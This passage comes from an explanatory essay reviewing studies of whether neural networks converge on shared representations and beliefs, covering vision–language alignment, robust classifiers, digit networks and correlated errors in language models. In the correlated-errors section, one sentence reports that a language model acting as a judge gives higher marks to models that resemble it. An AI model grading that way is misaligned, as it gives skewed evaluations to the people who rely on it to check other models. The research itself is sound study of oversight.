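*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known claim of convergence between networks. It argues that as vision models and language models get larger, they measure the distance between inputs in increasingly similar ways. Its hypothesis of a shared model of reality is named after Plato's ideal forms.

Their main test used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. A vision model processed the pictures, a language model processed the captions, and the neighbour measure with k = 10 compared the resulting representations. Better language models tended to score higher, which is surprising because they had learned from text and the vision models from images.

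The scores were still low. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, got 0.135 for one pair of models on the same material. That is about 14 times chance, but it means that, on average, fewer than two of the ten pictures nearest to a given picture had captions among the ten nearest to that picture's caption.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger models can also look more similar for reasons unrelated to the world. Measures such as CKA give unrelated networks a positive score, which grows with the number of neurons relative to the number of inputs. Larger models also have more layers, and researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. A pair with 12 and 24 layers therefore has 288 chances of a high score, and a pair with 24 and 48 has 1,152.

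To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues randomly re-paired the pictures and captions many times, repeating the whole procedure each time, including the search for the best layers. They counted only the part of the real score that exceeded nearly all the shuffled scores, and rescaled it so that a perfect score would still be 1. For example, if the real score is 0.40 and 95% of shuffled scores are below 0.30, the corrected score is (0.40 − 0.30)/(1 − 0.30), or about 0.14.

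Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It lowered the correlation between CKA scores and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the neighbour measure stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are near each other but not on an overall map, as with the two networks that swapped sharks and cars. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

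Koepke and colleagues doubted that even the neighbours match closely. In a collection of 1,024 pictures, a car's nearest neighbour may be the only other car. In a collection of millions, the nearest neighbours can be cars in the same pose for a vision model, but captions about the same make of car for a language model. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million, the score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The score didn't drop this way for pairs of image models or pairs of text models. They also found that the upward trend with language ability levelled off for recent models. In their view, vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the members of each differently.

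In the newest study, *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) try to explain why these tests conflict. They rank the measures by strength. Two networks that agree on all distances must agree on all neighbours, but networks can agree on all neighbours and still differ on distances, so one pair can pass a weak test and fail a strong one. Keeping k at ten while the collection grows also makes the test stricter, because ten neighbours are the nearest 1% of 1,024 pictures but the nearest 0.00007% of 15 million. When Shi and colleagues, like Koepke and colleagues, increased k in proportion to the collection, the score stayed fairly stable.

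Shi and colleagues also question the correction for model size. For the LLaMA-1 family of language models, the correction turned an upward trend in CKA (0.68) into a downward one (−0.85). They attribute this to reporting the best-matching layers. When they chose a middle or final layer of the language model in advance, the correction did not reverse the trend. So they consider it an open question whether models are converging on a single overall map.

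Other papers are more confident. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, though it finds no consensus on what the representations are converging towards. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) extends the question to models that predict the results of actions, and describes a more practical test called stitching. A researcher joins the early layers of one network to the late layers of another, usually through a small trained connector. If the combination works, the second network can use the first one's features. But a trained connector has to learn to translate between the networks, and success on the original task doesn't show that the two networks would answer every question alike.

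The case for shared broad categories is therefore good, but whether a detailed map is also shared is unsettled. Even a shared detailed map wouldn't establish shared beliefs, because the two networks that disagreed about whales had exactly the same map.

### When similar networks disagree more

*Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) measured both similarity and agreement in the same networks. The networks were image classifiers that had undergone adversarial training, which is meant to prevent errors like labelling an apple as a toaster. For each training picture, a program searches for the small change that most increases the network's error, and the network learns from the altered picture. The maximum size of the change, ε, determines how robust the network becomes.

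In 2022, Jones and colleagues proposed that robust networks for a given task learn much the same representations whatever their design. If so, researchers could study one robust network and learn about all of them. They relied mainly on CKA and on one dataset, ImageNet, which has photographs in 1,000 categories.

Klabunde and colleagues compared seven network designs on ImageNet at levels of robustness from ε = 0 (ordinary training) to ε = 3. They examined the last layer before the answer with four measures:

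- CKA, as defined above.
- Procrustes similarity, which rotates one network's representations to fit the other's as closely as possible and measures the mismatch that remains.
- Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of shared neighbours by the number of neighbours in either set. Two networks that share 5 of their 10 nearest neighbours score 5/15, or 0.33.
- Representation topology divergence, which compares features such as how the points form clusters.

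On ImageNet, all four showed representations becoming more alike as robustness increased, but the networks' predictions agreed less on ordinary photographs. Comparing the full probabilities also did not show their predictions converging.

Adversarial training makes networks less accurate on ordinary photographs, which complicates the comparison. The seven networks' average accuracy fell from about 76% with ordinary training to 63% at ε = 3. Klabunde and colleagues plot the agreement rates without listing the numbers, but the accuracies they list limit what those rates could be. With ordinary training, VGG-16 and Wide ResNet-50-4 had accuracies of 73.7% and 77.9%, so they had to agree on between 52% and 96% of photographs. At ε = 3, their accuracies were 56.8% and 69.7%, and the possible range was 26% to 87%.

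The observed agreement was well below the maximum, so the loss of accuracy didn't force the networks to disagree as much as they did. But relative to the possible range, agreement went up. For example, if this pair's agreement had dropped from 80% to 70%, it would have moved from 64% of the way up the old range to 72% of the way up the new one. Klabunde and colleagues give little weight to this relative increase, because reaching the bottom of the range would require the networks to overlap as little as possible in their correct answers and never make the same mistake. So agreement clearly fell, but it is less clear that robust networks disagree more than one would expect from their lower accuracy.

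Looking at individual photographs gives a better clue. If different representations caused the disagreements, the networks should represent the photographs they disagree on less similarly than the others. At ε = 3, the three measures that use the whole set of representations instead gave slightly higher similarity for the photographs the networks disagreed on. Jaccard similarity was lower for these photographs, but by less than one neighbour in ten.

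Klabunde and colleagues then removed each robust network's final layer, which turns features into labels, and trained a new one on the ordinary ImageNet pictures, leaving the rest of the network unchanged. The new versions agreed with each other more than the original robust networks did, and more than networks with ordinary training, except in pairs that included ResNet-18, a smaller network whose new version performed poorly. Agreement rose even though the new versions were less accurate than the originals, which would normally reduce it.

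The shared features could therefore support much more agreement than the original networks showed. Klabunde and colleagues suggest that a network's early layers settle before its late ones, so the final layers had little time to learn from features that had become similar. Their experiment doesn't isolate this cause, because it also changed the training pictures from adversarially altered ones to ordinary ones. But it does show that much of the disagreement came from how the networks used their features.

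A defender of premise 3, the claim that learners with the same variables accept the same propositions, could object that a classifier's concepts are in its final layer. The features might be things like fur and pointed ears, which only the final layer combines into "tabby cat". On this view, the robust networks shared the components of their concepts but not the concepts themselves. The experiment can't rule this out, because a classifier outputs labels without definitions. But if similar features aren't enough for shared concepts, most of the evidence from representational similarity, including the evidence for the Platonic hypothesis, is not evidence of concept convergence.

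Either way, networks with similar features agreed more when they received the same training in how to use those features. This fits the repaired version of premise 3, which includes shared evidence as well as shared variables.

The results also varied with the data. Klabunde and colleagues repeated the comparison on a 100-category subset of ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. On ordinary pictures, only Jaccard similarity rose reliably with robustness. Similarity was high at every level of robustness on the ImageNet subset, but not on CIFAR-10.

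Robustness had a more consistent effect on which features the networks relied on. To test this, Klabunde and colleagues took a picture from one category and altered it until a network represented it almost like a target picture from another category. The altered picture contained the features of the target that this network used. When the target was a picture of a fish, the pictures altered for robust networks gained its fins and texture but not its dark background. Pictures altered for ordinary networks looked almost unchanged. As robustness increased, networks gave more similar answers to each other's altered pictures, on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10. So more robust networks relied on more similar features, even though they gave different answers more often on ordinary photographs.

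### Equal accuracy after different lessons

Networks can also perform equally well without developing the same representations. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, trained pairs of small, initially identical networks to recognise handwritten digits. In each pair, one network learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, while the other learned 5 to 9 first. Both then trained on the same examples of all ten digits, in the same sequence.

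Mutlu counted a pair as matched when both networks were at least 97% accurate and their accuracies were within 0.2 percentage points of each other. Sixteen of the 20 pairs matched within 10,000 training steps. The representations of the two networks in each matched pair still differed by an average of 0.139, on a scale where 0 means a perfect CKA match in two chosen layers. The two networks also gave different answers to 3.06% of the test images.

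The average disagreement of 2.74% is small partly because accurate networks have little room to disagree. After 10,000 steps, the two groups of networks were wrong on about 1.40% and 1.52% of images on average, so a typical pair could disagree on at most about 2.9%. If the error and disagreement rates cover the same images, the networks made almost entirely different mistakes.

More shared training didn't remove the difference. Mutlu continued training five pairs for 50,000 steps, and the average difference in their representations was 0.190 at the end, compared with 0.153 after 10,000. With so few pairs, the increase may be due to chance, and Mutlu claims only that the difference didn't fade. Learning different digits first didn't cause the difference either. When one network began with upright digits and its partner with the same digits turned sideways, the matched pairs still differed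 by 0.162.

Mutlu froze the networks and, as in the ImageNet study, trained a new final layer on each. With 500 examples of each digit, the new layers' accuracies differed by only 0.09 percentage points on average. With 25 examples, the gap was about one point, though it could have been chance. Both networks evidently contained the information needed to tell the digits apart, but arranged it differently.

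Changing how the neurons respond to negative input also reduced the differences between networks. Ordinary "ReLU" neurons output zero whenever their input is negative, and can get stuck at zero. In five pairs of networks whose neurons let a little of the negative signal through, the representations differed by 0.115 after 50,000 steps, compared with 0.155 for similar pairs with ordinary neurons. The networks disagreed on 1.44% of images, compared with 2.56% for the ordinary pairs. Some of what looks like a lasting difference in concepts may therefore come from technical details of training. These were tiny networks on an easy task, so the size of the effect may differ in larger ones.

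Mutlu's networks are more relevant to the natural abstraction hypothesis than to premise 3. A defender of the hypothesis can say that both networks had the concept of a 7, in different coordinates, and the results from the new final layers support this. A defender of belief convergence has a harder time explaining why the networks got different images wrong despite having the same information, final lessons and accuracy.

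### Predictable disagreement

If differences between networks came only from accidents of training, nobody could predict from one network which inputs another would represent differently. Ma, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation*, tested whether this is possible. (In Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.)

They used three large vision models trained in different ways. For each picture, they found its 50 nearest neighbours in one model and measured what share of them were also its nearest neighbours in the other two. They then trained a small network to predict this share from only the first model's representation of the picture. On new pictures, the correlation between the predicted and true shares was 0.71 to 0.75, depending on which of the three was used as the first model. With other combinations of models,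 it was 0.70 to 0.77.

A correlation of 0.7 means that the predictor accounts for about half of the variation between pictures, so much of the disagreement is systematic. The natural abstraction hypothesis could explain this if models agree about clear examples of a category and differ about borderline ones, as people do about whales and fish. A more mundane explanation is that disagreement depends on how many similar pictures there are. If a picture has hundreds of near-equals, a tiny difference between models can change which 50 are nearest, whereas a picture in a small, isolated group will keep the same neighbours. The predictor could then do well just by learning which pictures are in crowded regions.

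The predictor also estimates only how much the models will disagree. Someone using it would know to be careful with a picture, but wouldn't know what answers the other models give for it.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

Language models answer questions about the world, so agreement between them is closer to agreement in belief than agreement between classifiers is. Shared mistakes are especially informative. Two models might both give Paris as the capital of France because that is the correct answer, but if both give Lyon, their agreement must have another explanation.

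*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models using two public leaderboards and a job-application screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would match a third of the time. Models with the same developer or architecture had more errors in common. Larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even with different developers and architectures.

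Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure that corrects agreement for accuracy. In simplified form, it is

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where the expected agreement is what two models of the same accuracy would reach if their errors were independent. On questions with four options, two models that are each right 90% of the time would be expected to agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 / 3, or about 81%. If they actually agree on 90%, they score about 0.46. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. They also found that a language model acting as a judge gives higher marks to models that resemble it, which is a problem for anyone who uses one model to check another.

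This is evidence that beliefs converge in some sense, but the models are coming to share errors rather than the one consistent picture of the world expected under the original argument.

Some shared errors have ordinary causes. A badly worded question or a wrong answer key will make every good model "wrong" in the same way, and such cases would make up a larger share of the errors of accurate models, which make few other mistakes. Some wrong options are also more plausible than others to anyone with partial knowledge of the subject.

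Neither study establishes that similar representations cause similar errors. Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, looked more directly at how the similarity of language models' representations relates to their behavior. They had every pair of 23 open models, including each model paired with a copy of itself, play four cooperative games and do four writing tasks. They separately calculated each pair's CKA on ordinary text.

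In one game, a model chose a secret word beginning with a given letter and gave a one-word hint, and its partner had to guess the word. The most similar pairs made about 66% more correct guesses than the least similar pairs. More similar pairs also did better at dividing a dollar without together asking for more than a dollar, and at contributing to a shared fund. The effect was weakest in a game where the best strategy is to choose zero, whoever the partner is.

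Pairs of more similar models were less original. In the writing tasks, the two models pooled their ideas before each wrote a piece, and ten attempts by similar pairs contained fewer distinct ideas than ten by dissimilar pairs. Writing quality showed no clear trend with similarity.

The word game is the most similar of these to the case of the customer and bartender who had to work out which drink the other meant. But a good hint depends on more than shared concepts. Two models could both have the concepts of a bank, a river and money, and still fail because one associates "river" with "bank" and the other associates it with "bridge". The dollar game depends on what each player expects the other to ask for, so players can succeed without sharing any other beliefs.

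Potter and colleagues' results held when they controlled for differences in general ability, and similarity remained the strongest predictor when they controlled for whether the models were identical, came from the same family, differed in size or split text into the same units. In the dollar game and the shared-fund game, similarity still mattered after they controlled for how close the players' choices were. But they point out that no direct measure exists of how much training data two models share. Similarity in the models' early layers was most closely related to behaviour, which suggested to them that a shared basic understanding of words is important, though shared training text could also produce this result.

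The lowest similarity score, 0.106, was between two models from a single family, Gemma 3, that differed mainly in size. Perhaps they do represent text very differently. But the low score could also be an artifact of the measure, since a few unusual inputs can dominate a CKA score, as Klabunde and colleagues mention.

### Shared concepts, shared data or shared truth

Models might agree because they have the same concepts, because they learned from the same text, or because they have each found the truth. These explanations are hard to separate using existing models, because the most capable ones tend to give more accurate answers and developers train on much of the same public text.

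An experiment could separate them by training new models on an invented country. Suppose the training text includes travellers' letters that say which of two towns is further north, and for some towns it also includes coordinates from which a model could work out the answer. The researchers write two versions of the text. Both use the same words, describe the same towns and give the same coordinates, but the letters sometimes conflict. One model learns from each version. The researchers first check that the two models have similar features for towns and directions, and then ask four kinds of question. Each explanation, on its own, predicts a different pattern:

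| Evidence in the two versions | Models copy the letters | Models find the truth | Shared concepts are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters agree and are right | Agree | Agree | Agree |
| Letters agree but are wrong, and the coordinates show it | Agree on the error | Agree on the right answer | Agree |
| Letters conflict, and the coordinates settle it | Disagree | Agree on the right answer | Agree |
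| Letters conflict, and there are no coordinates | Disagree | Agree only by chance | Agree |

Most tests of real models resemble the top row, where every explanation predicts the same result. Studies of shared errors come closer to the second row, but nobody knows exactly what data the models were trained on. The bottom row is the cleanest test of premise 3, since the models would share the same concepts but nothing else that could make them agree.

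Experiments of this kind are practical with small models like Krestnikov's. Krestnikov found that models tend to follow the more frequent answer, which favours copying, but the experiments compared true and false answers within single models, not two models with similar features.

The researchers could also find the source of a disagreement with the method that worked for image classifiers. They would freeze both models, train a new final layer on each with the same correct answers about *other* towns, then ask again about the disputed towns. If the models now agreed, they had represented the towns alike and only used the information differently. If they still disagreed, they had probably stored different locations for the same town, and a similarity score averaged over thousands of towns could easily miss that difference in their representations.
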